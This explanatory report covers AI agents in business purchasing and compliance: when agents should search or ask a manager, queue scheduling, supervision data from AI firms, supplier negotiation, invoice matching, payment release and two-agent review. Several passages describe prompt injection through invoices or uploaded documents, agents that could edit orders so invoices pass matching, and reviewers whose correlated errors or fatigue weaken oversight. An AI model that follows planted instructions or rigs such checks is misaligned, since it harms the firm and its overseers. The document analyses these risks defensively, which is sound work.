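where *h* is the cost of the manager's answer, *w* the cost of a period's delay, *a* the chance that the manager is available in a given period, and *c* the cost of a search. Suppose an answer and a period's delay each cost €10, and the manager is available half the time. The average wait is then two periods, so a successful search saves €30. If a search costs €6, the agent should keep trying while its chance of success is above 20 percent. With the chances in the table, it should search three times and then simply wait.

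The number of failures before the agent asks also depends on how harmful it is to interrupt the manager. In one of the paper's examples, the agent asks at once if an interruption is no worse than 1.5 periods of delay, after one failure if it is as bad as 3 periods, and after six failures if it is as bad as 60. Once it has asked, it stops searching after five failures in every case, because it can no longer avoid the interruption.

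### Why an agent with other work may ask sooner

The model shows that an agent with plenty to do can be better off asking the manager before searching the records. The table gives the expected cost in an example where a period's delay, an interruption and an answer each cost 1, a search costs 0.1, and the manager is available half the time. There is a 50 percent chance that the specification is in the records, and a search is certain to find it if it is there.

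| | Search first | Ask first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No other work | 3.10 | 3.30 |
| One period of other work | 3.60 | 3.55 |

A search takes a period that the agent could have spent on its other work, but the manager can answer while the agent works. An agent that still has to calculate delivery charges should therefore ask about the delivery time straight away. Asking first is better here only because the agent can still search if the manager is away. If the software prevented it from searching after it asked, asking first would cost 4.00.

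Asking first saves only 0.05, and it makes the manager more likely to have to answer (75 percent instead of 50). If the burden of an answer on the manager were 1.2 instead of 1, the two choices would be equally good. The direction of the effect is more reliable than its size. In at least 88 percent of the settings Wang and colleagues examined, the best plan had the manager answer more when there was an extra unit of work. A firm that judges its agents by how rarely they ask may therefore reward some for slowing the work.

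### Why the manager can't just rank the questions

The manager could give each waiting question a score for urgency and answer the highest first. Wang and colleagues prove that no score based only on a task's own details always picks the right question. In their example, the manager can answer one question in every period, and three purchases are waiting:

- Purchase A costs 4 per period of delay, and a search has a 75 percent chance of settling it.
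- Purchase B costs 1 per period, and a search has a 10 percent chance.
- Purchase C costs 0.5 per period, and only the manager can settle it.

| Waiting purchases | Cost if the manager answers A first | Cost if the manager answers B first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A and B | 6.10 | 6.14 |
| A, B and C | 7.65 | 7.36 |

If only A and B are waiting, the manager should start with A, the urgent one. If C joins them, the manager should start with B, even though A and B haven't changed. A's agent will probably find its own answer while the manager answers B, so the manager can answer C next. If the manager starts with A, both B and C will probably still be waiting afterwards.

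The wrong order costs about 4 percent more here, so a simple ranking may be good enough for many firms. Wang and colleagues also say that approximate rankings can be useful.

### The Pairwise Coordination Policy

The exact best plan takes too long to compute for more than a few tasks, because the number of possible situations grows exponentially. The *Pairwise Coordination Policy* (PCP) approximates it with problems small enough to solve exactly. It works out the lowest expected cost of each task as if that task had a manager to itself, and the lowest cost of each pair of tasks that share one. If *Vᵢ* and *Vⱼ* are the costs of two tasks alone and *Vᵢⱼ* their cost together, the price of sharing is

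Δ*ᵢⱼ* = *Vᵢⱼ* − *Vᵢ* − *Vⱼ*.

Suppose two agents have no other work and only the manager can help them. Each period of delay costs one agent 4 and the other 1, and the manager is available half the time. The less urgent agent goes second and waits two extra periods on average, at a cost of 1 each, so the price is 2.

PCP estimates the cost of a group by adding the costs of the single tasks and the prices of all the pairs. For 20 agents, that means 20 single-task problems and 190 pairs. In each period, the controller compares plans for who searches, who works, who asks and whom the manager answers. It picks the plan with the lowest total of immediate cost and estimated cost of the remaining work.

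Wang and colleagues tested this on 864 synthetic cases. Each had only three or four tasks, so they could compute the best possible plan for comparison.

| Policy | Average cost above the optimum | Worst case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PCP | 0.07% | 1.9% |
| Treat each task as if it had its own manager | 1.2% | 21% |
| Always ask, most urgent first | 31% | 236% |
| Search once, then ask | 43% | 138% |
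| Always ask, in random order | 59% | 331% |

PCP cost 18 to 31 percent less on average than the three simple rules at the bottom of the table. Most of that saving comes from deciding sensibly, for each task, whether to search or ask. The policy in the second row does only this and ignores the queue, and PCP improved on it by just 1.1 percent. A firm with four agents could therefore get nearly all the benefit without coordinating them, if each one decides sensibly when to search.

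Coordination is worth more in larger groups. In simulations, PCP's saving over the policy that ignores the queue grew from 2.3 percent with four tasks to 12.1 percent with 48. The saving came mainly from more searching, since an agent that finds its own answer also shortens the wait for the others. But the optimum for these larger groups is unknown, so PCP could not be compared with it, and PCP's cost has been proven to be at most twice the optimum only for cases where no search can succeed any more.

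PCP also needs estimates of how often searches succeed and how often the manager is available. Wrong estimates usually did little harm, but in the worst case the cost was 10 percent above the optimum. When the estimate of the manager's availability was 0.2 too low, PCP did slightly worse on average than the policy that ignores the queue.

### Testing it with purchasing agents

Wang and colleagues then gave the work to language-model agents running on GPT-6.1 Sol. Each agent had to choose the cheapest of four suppliers that could deliver within a limit it had not been told. It first picked out the current quotes from a list that also contained drafts and outdated versions, then calculated each supplier's full cost. A search returned six documents, which included the real limit only if the search succeeded. A script played the manager and always gave the right limit.

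The researchers ran ten groups of four purchases in each of four settings. The table shows the average cost.

| Manager available | Cost of a search | PCP | Ignoring the queue | Always ask | Search once, then ask |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always | 0.1 | 12.6 | 12.9 | 13.4 | 20.1 |
| Always | 1.5 | 13.4 | 13.4 | 13.4 | 25.3 |
| A quarter of the time | 0.1 | 31.5 | 33.1 | 42.1 | 44.5 |
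| A quarter of the time | 1.5 | 40.3 | 46.6 | 46.6 | 45.4 |

Counting the delay to other waiting agents made much difference only in the last row. A search there has a 24 percent chance of saving the agent about 4.5 periods, so the expected saving is about 1.1 periods, but the search takes the equivalent of 1.5. An agent that counts only its own savings therefore never searches. If one other agent is waiting behind it, success also saves that agent about four periods, which raises the expected saving to about 2.0, more than the search takes.

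PCP saved 11.2 percent on average in this setting, with a standard deviation of 27 points across the ten groups. That result alone could easily be luck, because the cost depends heavily on when the manager turns up. The model provides better evidence. It had predicted a saving of 9.4 percent, and it showed that the individual decisions of the policy that ignored the queue were much more costly than PCP's.

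The agents made no mistakes in any run. They recognized all 91 successful searches and rejected all 276 sets of documents that lacked the real limit. The researchers could therefore attribute every difference in cost to coordination, but the test included no wrong answers from anyone.

### A manager who is never wrong

The model assumes that every answer and every successful search is correct, and that an agent never acts on a guess. It also assumes that the manager's availability is spread evenly over time, although people often answer several questions in one sitting. For such a manager, having questions ready when the session starts would matter more than putting them in perfect order.

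The assumption about correct answers matters most. Wang and colleagues say behavioral research supports it, citing a study by Fügener and colleagues. But by Wang and colleagues' own summary, that study found that working with AI goes well only if people can judge their own abilities, which is a reason to expect some wrong answers.

A fixed error rate would be easy to add. If the manager's answer is wrong with probability *e* and a wrong answer costs *R* to repair, each answer costs *h* + *eR* instead of *h*. In the earlier example, a 10 percent error rate and a €200 repair would raise the value of a successful search from €30 to €50. The agent should then search four times instead of three, if the records are reliable.

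Errors that become more common as the manager gets busier are harder to allow for. Suppose a manager gets 2 percent of answers wrong when answering 10 questions an hour, and 10 percent wrong when answering 30. Three times as many questions then produce fifteen times as many wrong answers. PCP charges each question for the delay it causes others but not for the errors it causes in other answers, so if people do make more errors when they are busier, PCP sends them too many questions.

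The kind of question also matters. A manager asked for the longest acceptable delivery time has to supply a fact, and probably knows it, while one asked "May I run this command?" can get rid of the request by clicking "yes". Most of the evidence about tired supervisors concerns approval requests like this one.

### How many agents people supervise

Few people outside AI companies supervise enough agents for this to matter yet. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) counted how many agents each Codex user ran at once during a week in June 2026, treating two agents as simultaneous if their work overlapped for more than 30 seconds.

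| | Never more than one agent at once | Five or more at some point |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Individual users | 64% | Few |
| Users in organizations | 67% | Few |
| OpenAI staff | 11% | 29% |

Most outside users who ran agents in parallel never had more than two at a time. Axios' *Office workers drive OpenAI's Codex growth* (2026) reports much more parallel use in the same month, with more than 60 percent of users running several tasks at once at some point in the day. Johnston and colleagues' numbers are more trustworthy because Johnston and colleagues explain how they counted.

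OpenAI employees in the 99th percentile of agent use had about 71 hours of agent work running per day, the equivalent of three agents working around the clock. Either some of the work ran while the employee was asleep or many more than three agents ran during the day, so nobody could have watched all of it.

### When attention runs out

Anthropic's staff are further along than most in using agents. Nathan Wilmers and three colleagues studied them in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, published in October 2026. By August, the agents that employees directed were working six hours for every human hour, according to Diario TI's *Anthropic registra una menor proporción de contrataciones técnicas iniciales*. The study assumed a 40-hour week for people and added up the running time of agents and their subagents, so the ratio measures activity rather than the value of the work.

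TechRadar's *Anthropic says its workforce has been getting older* reports that those agents spent about 80 percent of their session time waiting for a person. At that rate, five open sessions are equivalent to one agent working continuously. *'An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes the figure as a share of session delays, but TechRadar and Diario TI both describe it as a share of session time.

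A waiting agent isn't necessarily a problem, since its owner may be at lunch with no urgent tasks open. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, notes that the study never discusses whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. In Wang and colleagues' terms, the loss depends on the cost of delay, which is close to zero for an unimportant task. The 80 percent figure therefore shows that people are slower than their agents, but not how much the business loses as a result.

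The reading estimate is more worrying, because in non-technical departments, reading everything the agents wrote would take more than half of each person's working week. Meetings also take up 20 percent more of the median employee's time than a year earlier. Employees probably don't read everything, but the estimate doesn't measure how much they skip or whether the skipped parts mattered.

Employees also have trouble telling which request to answer first. NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why* quotes one engineer on "an army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention". In *At Anthropic, AI agents wait on people 80% of the time*, Fortin (2026) reports that another compared the work to babysitting, because children can make as much fuss about an unopened juice box as about a cut finger. PCP would not solve this by itself, because it needs a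 delay cost for every task. If the agents supplied those costs and each rated its own task as urgent, the controller couldn't tell which task should come first either. Deadlines in the order system would be a safer source for the costs.

Some employees have built tools to sort agents' requests, which adds to their work. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that setting up, directing and supervising AI systems accounted for 22 percent of interactive sessions in spring 2026, up from 10 percent the previous autumn.

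### Approving, interrupting and looking away

Anthropic also studied how its customers supervise agents, using millions of interactions, many of them with its coding tool, Claude Code. The figures use three different bases and can't be combined:

| What people did | How often |
| --- | --- |
| Approved a request for permission | 93% of requests |
| Let the agent run a whole session without approvals | About 20% of sessions for new users, over 40% after about 750 sessions |
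| Interrupted the agent | About 5% of work steps for new users, 9% for experienced ones |

The approval rate comes from Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion*, and the other figures come from The Decoder. Anthropic interprets these figures as a change in strategy as users gain experience. New users check each step beforehand, so they have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong.

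Growing trust may explain only part of the change. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a repost of Anthropic's February study, points out that Claude Code asks for approval of every action by default, so some users may simply have taken a while to change the setting. People who reach 750 sessions may also have trusted the tool more from the start. Most users were writing code, where a mistake is often easier to undo than a payment.

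Interrupting an agent works only if the person is watching, and they have less attention for each agent when five are running. The longest runs are also getting longer. CFA UK's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)* reports that in these runs Claude Code works for over 45 minutes before stopping, up from under 25 three months earlier. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, call it an error to treat an available takeover button as proof of effective control.

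People may also stop checking because the agents are usually right. According to a Drexel University professor whose views were reported by Inc. Russia, an employee learns over months of reliable output that checking rarely changes the result. When the system fails, the firm still expects that employee to step in and take responsibility for the error. Unlike the consent fatigue that NIST warns about, this can affect someone who gets only three requests a day.

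The 93 percent approval rate doesn't prove that people approve without thinking, because careful reviewers could produce the same rate. If seven of every 100 requests are bad, a careful reviewer would approve 93 percent by rejecting those seven. A reviewer who rejected seven at random would have the same approval rate but would miss more than six of the bad ones on average.

A firm can tell the two apart by occasionally adding a request that it knows is wrong and that its systems will not carry out even if someone approves it. If reviewers reject 28 of 40 such requests, they catch about 70 percent of errors, and the firm can use that rate in the threshold formula. The firm should also compare the catch rate in busy and quiet hours. If it falls sharply when the queue is long, sending people fewer questions will help more than putting the questions in a better order.

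## How much purchasing do agents do on their own?

Agents can now do part of the work at almost every step of a firm's purchasing, from the request to the payment. In most of the systems that vendors describe, a person still approves the choice of supplier, and a person or a separate system releases the money. The main exception is small supplier negotiations, where some firms let software agree the terms on its own.

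### From request to payment

Suppose an office manager needs 50 desks, and the firm uses agents about as widely as current products allow.

| Step | What an agent can do | What it may commit the firm to | What people decide |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Need | Check the request against company policy | Nothing | The manager makes the request |
| Supplier choice | Invite bids and compare them | Usually nothing | A buyer approves the winner |
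| Negotiation | Exchange offers | Terms within set limits, at some firms | A buyer sets the limits and often approves the deal |
| Order | Fill in and send the order | The full price, up to its spending limit | A manager approves larger orders |
| Receipt | Compare the delivery note with the order | Nothing directly | Warehouse staff count the desks |
| Matching | Compare the invoice with the order and the delivery | Small price differences | A buyer settles larger ones |
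| Payment | Group approved invoices and prepare the transfers | Nothing until the release | A person or a separate system releases the money |

The early steps are the easiest to automate, because a mistake there seldom does much harm. Coupa (2026), which sells purchasing software, released agents in May that set up requests for bids and compare the replies. In *The Agentic Enterprise Is Here*, Lombardo (2026), Coupa's technology chief, says that after an employee submits a request, the agent checks policy, picks a template, and adds the items and suppliers. It then either publishes the invitation to bid or sends it to staff with an explanation. Lombardo promises a human "always in the loop", but since the agent can publish the invitation itself, that person presumably comes in later, before the firm awards the contract.

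People can also make their decision before the bidding starts. *Procurement in the Age of Automation*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, describes how this works in Walmart's online auctions. Buyers and department heads first agree how much weight to give quality, service, cost and other criteria. Up to 150 suppliers then bid in several rounds over about two hours. Walmart's policy is to give the winner the business without negotiating afterwards, so the buyers and department heads have largely decided what kind of supplier will win when they set the weights.

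Confirming receipt of goods is the hardest purchasing step to hand over to an agent. A delivery note shows only what the supplier claims to have delivered, so a person still has to count what arrived.

Coupa says more than 450 of its customers use its agents in production, but that figure doesn't measure how many purchases the agents handle. The McKinsey survey described earlier suggests that few organizations were scaling agents in supply-chain management.

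### Limits, offers and approval

Large companies rarely negotiate with their smallest suppliers, because a buyer's time can cost more than the discount is worth. Pactum sells a chatbot that negotiates with them. According to *This A.I. startup is saving Walmart and other big companies millions* (Kahn, 2021), the customer first states what it wants on price, delivery, payment dates and quality guarantees, which of these it would trade for another, and which limits the chatbot must never cross. The chatbot then asks the supplier about its priorities and looks for the deal worth most to the customer that the supplier will still find satisfactory.

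For example, a firm might spend €50,000 a year on boxes and pay for them after 30 days. Its buyer lets the chatbot offer payment after 10 days in return for a discount, provided the firm gains at least €500 a year, and forbids any change to the guarantee against defects. The exchange could go like this:

1. The chatbot asks for a 5 percent discount, and the supplier refuses.
2. The chatbot asks whether the supplier would rather have faster payment or a longer contract. The supplier chooses faster payment.
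3. The chatbot offers payment after 10 days for a 3 percent discount.
4. The supplier offers 2 percent.

That discount is worth €1,000 a year. If borrowing costs the firm 8 percent a year, paying 20 days earlier costs about €220, so the firm gains about €780 and the chatbot can accept. A 1 percent discount would gain the firm only €280, and the chatbot would have to refuse it or refer it to the buyer. The chatbot would also have to refer any change to the guarantee, however large the discount.

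Firms differ on whether a person approves the deals their software negotiates. Revilla and Saenz (2025), in *How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations*, report that a human expert approves the final agreement at Maersk, the shipping company. At Walmart, software negotiates restocking terms for frequently purchased, low-margin items without human approval. The buyer has in effect approved those deals by setting the software's limits. In a campaign, as Pactum's *Capture savings* uses the term, the customer sets its request and limits once for all the suppliers involved, so one wrong entry can spoil hundreds of deals.

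### What Walmart gained

Walmart began its program with Pactum in 2021. Fox Business' *Walmart using AI to negotiate cost, purchase terms with vendors* says the chatbot handled smaller contracts for equipment that Walmart uses rather than goods it sells, and closed deals in days instead of weeks. By 2023, Walmart had reached deals with 68 percent of the suppliers and saved an average of 3 percent, according to Gizmodo, citing Bloomberg. If the contracts were of similar size, Walmart saved about 2 percent of the total value of the contracts it tried to renegotiate.

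MIT Sloan Management Review reports a much higher average saving, 7 to 10 percent, after Walmart extended the chatbot to mid-sized suppliers and more countries, though the figures may cover different contracts. In return for these savings, suppliers got earlier payment, better termination terms or a chance to sell more. Some of these concessions cost Walmart money, so the reported saving overstates the gain if it leaves those costs out.

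About three-quarters of suppliers said they preferred the chatbot to a human negotiator, but small suppliers might hesitate to tell Walmart that they dislike its software. Many suppliers had also never been able to negotiate with Walmart before, so for them the chatbot replaced a standard contract rather than a human buyer.

These early tools could make only the trades that people had programmed. According to MIT Sloan Management Review, their outcomes are deterministic, which rules out surprises. A language model that writes its own offers can produce unexpected outcomes.

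### When language models bargain

A negotiation has a surplus to divide if the buyer values the goods at more than they cost the seller. If a desk costs the seller €300 and is worth €400 to the buyer, the surplus is €100. A buyer who gets 40 percent of it pays €360.

Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations between language-model agents. The buyer had private information about demand, and each offer set a quantity and a total payment. The agents reached agreement in 98.9 percent of negotiations. But the weakest group of models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2 percent of negotiations, compared with 0.6 percent for the middle group and none for the strongest.

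Liang and Xu left out the approval rules and cost checks that a firm would normally add. A program that calculates the profit on every proposed contract and rejects any that would lose money would have stopped the weak models' worst mistakes. This check is easier for the seller, who knows what a desk costs, than for a buyer, who has to estimate what it is worth.

The price also depended on which company made the models. The table shows the average result when both sides used the same model, with the desk's price added as an illustration.

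| Maker of the models | Buyer's share of the surplus | Price of the desk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 40% | €360 |
| Google | 50% | €350 |
| Alibaba | 70% | €330 |

Among models from the same company, the stronger one generally got the better deal. Against a GPT-5.2 seller, the buyer's share of the surplus fell from 37.9 to 35.2 percent when the weaker GPT-5-mini replaced GPT-5.2 as the buyer. Strength was a poor predictor of results between models from different companies. Alibaba's strongest model kept only 27 percent of the surplus when it sold to other companies' models, the worst result of any seller in those pairings. A firm that chooses a model by its general test scores could get a poor negotiator, although newer versions may behave differently.

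Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested the effect of model strength using real belongings. Agents interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, then traded for them in an office marketplace without asking anyone to approve a deal. In the real version, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, and they made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. Anthropic also ran three simulated versions, two of which gave about half the participants the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5.

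For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. Each difference was roughly an eighth of the average price, which was about $20. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bike when Opus was the seller and $38 when Haiku was.

People hardly noticed the difference between the two models and rated their deals as equally fair. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed version and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results. If people had no real preference, a split at least this uneven would still occur about a third of the time. A firm with a weak purchasing agent may also not notice that it is getting worse deals, unless it compares its prices with what others pay.

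Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect on prices in Project Deal. In Liang and Xu's experiment, by contrast, one instruction gave a number for each side's patience, meaning how much of a deal's value remained after another round of offers. This instruction accounted for 90 percent of the explained variation in how the agents divided the surplus. Models may respond better to a stated loss from delay than to a request to be tough. But each agent also knew the other's number, and a real supplier would have little reason to believe a buyer's claim to be patient.

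Comparisons with people are less detailed. *Personality engineering with AI agents*, a 2026 survey of negotiation research, summarizes a study in which language-model agents bargained much as humans do but were more likely to reach a deal. In another study, groups of people and groups of agents produced a similar total surplus. The agents made cautious proposals that others usually accepted, while people asked for more and were refused more often. Reaching a deal is a poor measure of success on its own, since an agent can do so by accepting a loss.

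Agents may also fail to use a strong bargaining position. In *LLM Rationalis?* (2025), some sellers had good alternatives to a deal and plenty of time, and others had neither. The possible prices ran from $225,000 to $235,000. Three of the four models settled on the same median price in both cases, and with the fourth, the weak seller got $8,700 more than the strong one. A buyer who knows that a supplier is desperate to sell would do better to set a lower price limit than to rely on the agent to exploit the supplier's weakness.

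A purchase can be unwise even at a good price. One Project Deal participant ended up with the same model of snowboard he already owned. A short approval step or a list of what he owned would probably have caught the duplicate.

### An invoice 4 percent above the order

In this invented case, the firm has ordered 50 desks at €350 each, or €17,500 in total. They all arrive, but the supplier bills €364 per desk, or €18,200, which is €700 too much. Firms catch such differences by *three-way matching*, which means comparing the invoice with the order and the record of what arrived. This firm lets its invoice agent accept differences of up to €100 per invoice.

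| | What they do about the €700 | What they can't do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Invoice agent | Notices it and puts the invoice on hold | Accept the difference or change the order |
| Purchasing agent | Searches the contract and emails for a reason, and tells the buyer | Approve the new price |
| Buyer, a person | Accepts the price or disputes it | Release the payment |
| Payment agent | Leaves the invoice out of the next batch | Remove the hold |

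As with the duplicate invoice, the hold is reliable only if the system enforces it, in this case by preventing the payment agent from selecting unapproved invoices.

If the contract lets the supplier pass on a rise in steel prices, the buyer can approve €364 and have the order corrected. If the supplier made a mistake, it should send a new invoice. The agent may also have misread the original. Lombardo claims more than 96 percent accuracy for the technology behind Coupa's invoice processing. If that meant errors in 4 percent of invoices, a firm with 1,000 invoices would have 40 to correct, so it makes sense to reread the original before accusing the supplier.

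An invoice agent that could edit orders could make any invoice match, for example by raising the order price to the invoiced €364. PYMNTS's *How CFOs Are Building Approval Controls Finance Agents Can’t Break* (2026) warns about the extreme case, in which a single agent has access to email, purchasing, accounts and payments, which puts decades of financial controls under one identity.

The agent also has to compare prices line by line. If only 48 desks had arrived and the supplier had billed €364 for each, the invoice would have come to €17,472. That is €28 less than the order total, so an agent that compared only the totals would have approved the overcharge.

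A limit in euros works better here than a percentage. Four percent of a €50 invoice is €2, which is too little to be worth reviewing, while 1 percent of a €1 million invoice is €10,000. As with small purchases, the firm also needs a running total for each supplier. Otherwise, a supplier could add €99 to every invoice without triggering a review.

Companies already sell products that do this matching. Precoro (2026) advertises software that reads invoices, matches them to orders and sends them to the right approver. Braintree's *Keeping the human in the finance loop* (2026) says Microsoft's agents can handle supplier invoices from end to end, but leaves finance managers to decide where the automation should stop. Braintree is a consultancy for that Microsoft software.

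### Who releases the money?

In August 2026, Coupa (2026) announced that its Payment Batch Creation Agent had "autonomously" run 14 batches, containing 2,395 payments worth $20.1 million, in its first five weeks in production. The figures are the company's own, and CFOtech interprets them as the results of a single customer.

According to PYMNTS's *One AI Agent, 2,395 Payments. Still No Final Say*, the agent acts "autonomously" only up to the last step, and a person or a separate system has to approve the release before any money moves. An undated Coupa brochure says that each batch is approved under the customer's own delegation-of-authority rules. If those rules let a separate system approve a batch, the money could go out without anyone reviewing the batch.

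The average batch contained 171 payments and totaled about $1.4 million. An approver who spent 30 seconds on each payment would need almost an hour and a half. They are more likely to check the total and a few unusual entries, so the firm has to catch mistakes like the €700 overcharge earlier, at the matching stage.

Coupa also reports that one company saved $2,000 in staff costs in a week, for about $27 in AI credits, but gives no error rate for the payments. One wrong payment of average size, about $8,400, would cancel four weeks of such savings if the company couldn't recover it.

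A pilot by the payment companies BILL, Visa and Billtrust goes further by having agents start and complete payments through suppliers' own websites, but only for already approved invoices (Bramwell, *BILL Payment Agent Completes Approved Invoice Payments in First Live Supplier-Portal Pilot*, 2026). Approval matters even more in such a system because the agent makes the payment itself.

### When a supplier changes its bank account

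Now suppose the desk invoice is correct, but an email asks the firm to pay it into a new account. The invoice passes three-way matching because the price and quantity match the order. If the email came from a criminal, the firm loses the whole €17,500, which is 25 times the overcharge in the previous case, and the real supplier will still expect to be paid.

A transaction's value is a poor guide to this risk because changing a supplier's account number involves no payment but redirects every later one. A next invoice of €300 would pass any reasonable spending limit. But if the firm pays that supplier €6,000 a month and the supplier takes two months to complain, the criminal gets €12,000 or more. An overcharge is also easier to recover than a payment sent to a criminal, since the firm knows whom to ask and can deduct the money from the supplier's next bill.

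The firm should therefore treat every change to a supplier's bank account as high-risk, whatever the next invoice is worth. A person should call the supplier on a number the firm already had, never one from the email, and the system should block payments to the new account until that person confirms it. The agent that reads invoices shouldn't be able to edit bank details, because an invoice can contain hidden instructions to change them.

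Software can help with part of this. Lombardo describes an agent that screens suppliers' bank documents for manipulation before an account becomes active. It should catch a doctored bank statement but may miss a genuine one from an account that the criminal opened, because only the request is false.

Payment rules that flag unusual cases have a similar gap. PYMNTS reports that otherwise automatic payments can still need human review when the location is unusual or the amount is large. A location rule would flag an account in a country where the supplier has never done business, but not a new account at a nearby bank. To catch that, the system needs to compare the account number with the one on the last payment.

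Waiting for the phone call can delay payment to an honest supplier by a few days. If the firm can't wait, paying the old account is usually safer than paying the new one. If the supplier has closed the old account, the bank will normally return the payment, and the firm can send it again once someone has confirmed the change.

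## Can agents keep one another within the rules?

Most of the controls in the desk example compare a transaction with a rule. Firms call this *compliance* work and have begun to give it to agents too. A firm might have one agent do the work and a second agent check it. That helps only if the second agent notices what the first one missed and can act on it.

### Compliance work for agents

Banks have more compliance work than most firms because the law requires them to know who their customers are and to report suspicious transfers. *Agentic AI for Financial Crime Compliance* (2025) describes a prototype system of agents for the first five kinds of work in this table. The last kind exists in almost any firm.

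| Work | Example of what an agent does | Example of a costly mistake |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Identity check | Compares a new customer's documents with official registers | Accepts a forged passport |
| Transaction monitoring | Flags unusual payments | Overlooks a series of small transfers |
| Alert triage | Decides which flagged payments need an investigator | Closes a real case |
| Investigation | Traces the money and collects evidence | Follows the wrong account |
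| Reporting | Drafts the report to the authorities | States the wrong amount |
| Policy review | Compares an expense claim or contract with the firm's rules | Cites a rule that doesn't exist |

About two-thirds of the burden of this work at financial firms comes from identifying, screening and monitoring customers.

### How often they get it wrong

*Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026) compared several ways of deciding which money-laundering alerts to pass to an investigator. Fixed rules caught 78 percent of the alerts that deserved it, but only 18 percent of those they passed on were real cases. A language model working from the alert alone caught 60 percent, and 31 percent of those it passed on were real. For every 100 real cases, that gives:

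| | Real cases passed on | Real cases missed | False alarms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed rules | 78 | 22 | 355 |
| Language model alone | 60 | 40 | 134 |

The paper compares the model and the rules by F1, a combined score that gives equal weight to catching real cases and avoiding false alarms. The model scored 0.41 and the rules 0.29. A bank that worries more about missed cases than false alarms might still prefer the rules. When the system first retrieved relevant evidence for the model, the model's score rose to 0.59, and further checks on whether the decision depended on that evidence raised it to 0.62.

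Without retrieval, the model also had a "policy hallucination" rate of 14 percent, citing policies that were not in the collection it was supposed to apply. Ordinary software can catch this by looking up every rule the agent cites, but it can't as easily tell whether a real rule applies to the case.

*Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) reports results from a system in use that looks for *money mules*, people who let criminals pass money through their accounts. The system replaced five rule-based reports. The share of alerts that proved useful rose from 61 to 89 percent, while the number of alerts rose from 211 to 302 a month. Useful alerts roughly doubled, from about 129 to 269 a month, and false ones fell from about 82 to 33. These figures cover only flagged accounts, so they don't show how many mules the new system or the old reports missed.

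The language model in that system only explains each alert, and a human analyst judges the alert. Analysts said the explanations made alerts easier to assess. A fluent explanation could also make a false alert more convincing, but their feedback doesn't measure this.

Checking an agent's investigation can take a lot of work. In *AMLBench* (2026), GPT-6 Astra investigated real thefts and laundering of cryptocurrency. It made 19 tool calls in the Bancor case and 354 in the Bybit case, where it also used about 50 times as many tokens. A reviewer might have to repeat much of that work to confirm the Bybit result independently. If they read only the final report, they could judge only whether it sounded plausible.

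### Segregation of duties

*Segregation of duties* is the rule that no person or agent may both carry out and approve a sensitive transaction. At a payments company, for example, one employee collects a new customer's documents and recommends opening an account, and another approves it. A dishonest employee then needs an accomplice, and a mistake gets through only if both employees miss it.

A firm can have one agent recommend a decision and another approve it. This separation works only if each agent has its own credentials and the system rejects an approval from the agent that made the recommendation. The approving agent also needs to see the customer's documents, not just the first agent's summary of them.

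Agents weaken both protections, though. An agent doesn't take bribes, but instructions planted in an uploaded document can mislead it. If both agents use the same model and read the same document, a trick that works on one will probably work on the other, and the criminal then doesn't need an accomplice. It would be safer for the approving agent to get some of its evidence elsewhere, such as directly from a company register. And if one employee can edit both agents' instructions, that employee controls both halves of the transaction, whatever credentials the agents have.

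The protection against honest mistakes depends on how similar the two agents' mistakes are.

### What a shared blind spot costs

Suppose two agents each decide whether to accept a customer, and each is wrong 4 percent of the time. If they agree, the decision stands, and if they disagree, a person decides. Let *p* be the error rate and *ρ* the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the agents are always wrong together. The chance that both are wrong is

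*p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*).

For 10,000 customers, that gives:

| Correlation | Both agents wrong | Agents disagree |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 16 | 768 |
| 0.25 | 112 | 576 |
| 0.5 | 208 | 384 |
| 1 | 400 | 0 |

If the two agents' errors are independent, the second agent reduces the number of wrong decisions from 400 to 16. If their errors have a correlation of 0.25, seven times as many wrong decisions get through. Testing each agent separately would give the same 4 percent error rate in every row.

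The last column is the more misleading one for a manager. As the correlation rises, the agents disagree less and send fewer cases to staff, so the worst pair looks like the most reliable and the cheapest to run. The firm can tell such a pair from a reliable one only by testing both agents on cases it already knows the answer to.

### How alike are two models' mistakes?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong. Models agreed substantially more often when they came from the same developer or had the same underlying architecture, and when they were more accurate. On one set of tests, according to *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time. If they had picked at random among three wrong answers, they would have agreed a third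 of the time. Some of this extra agreement may come from questions with one very tempting wrong answer, which could fool people too.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, using a measure that corrects for the models' accuracy. Question difficulty explained little of this trend. A firm that upgrades both of its agents may therefore get fewer errors, but the second agent may miss a larger share of those that remain.

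Using a different model as the reviewer helps, but perhaps less than one would hope. *When Does a Second Model Help?* had models look for defects and compared their lists. The overlap, measured as shared findings divided by all distinct findings, was 52.2 percent for two reviews by the same model and 37 to 46 percent for reviews by different models. If each review lists 100 defects, a second review by the same model adds about 31 new ones, and one by a different model adds 37 to 46. The paper presents these figures as a description of overlap, not a test of correlated errors, and some of the findings may be wrong.

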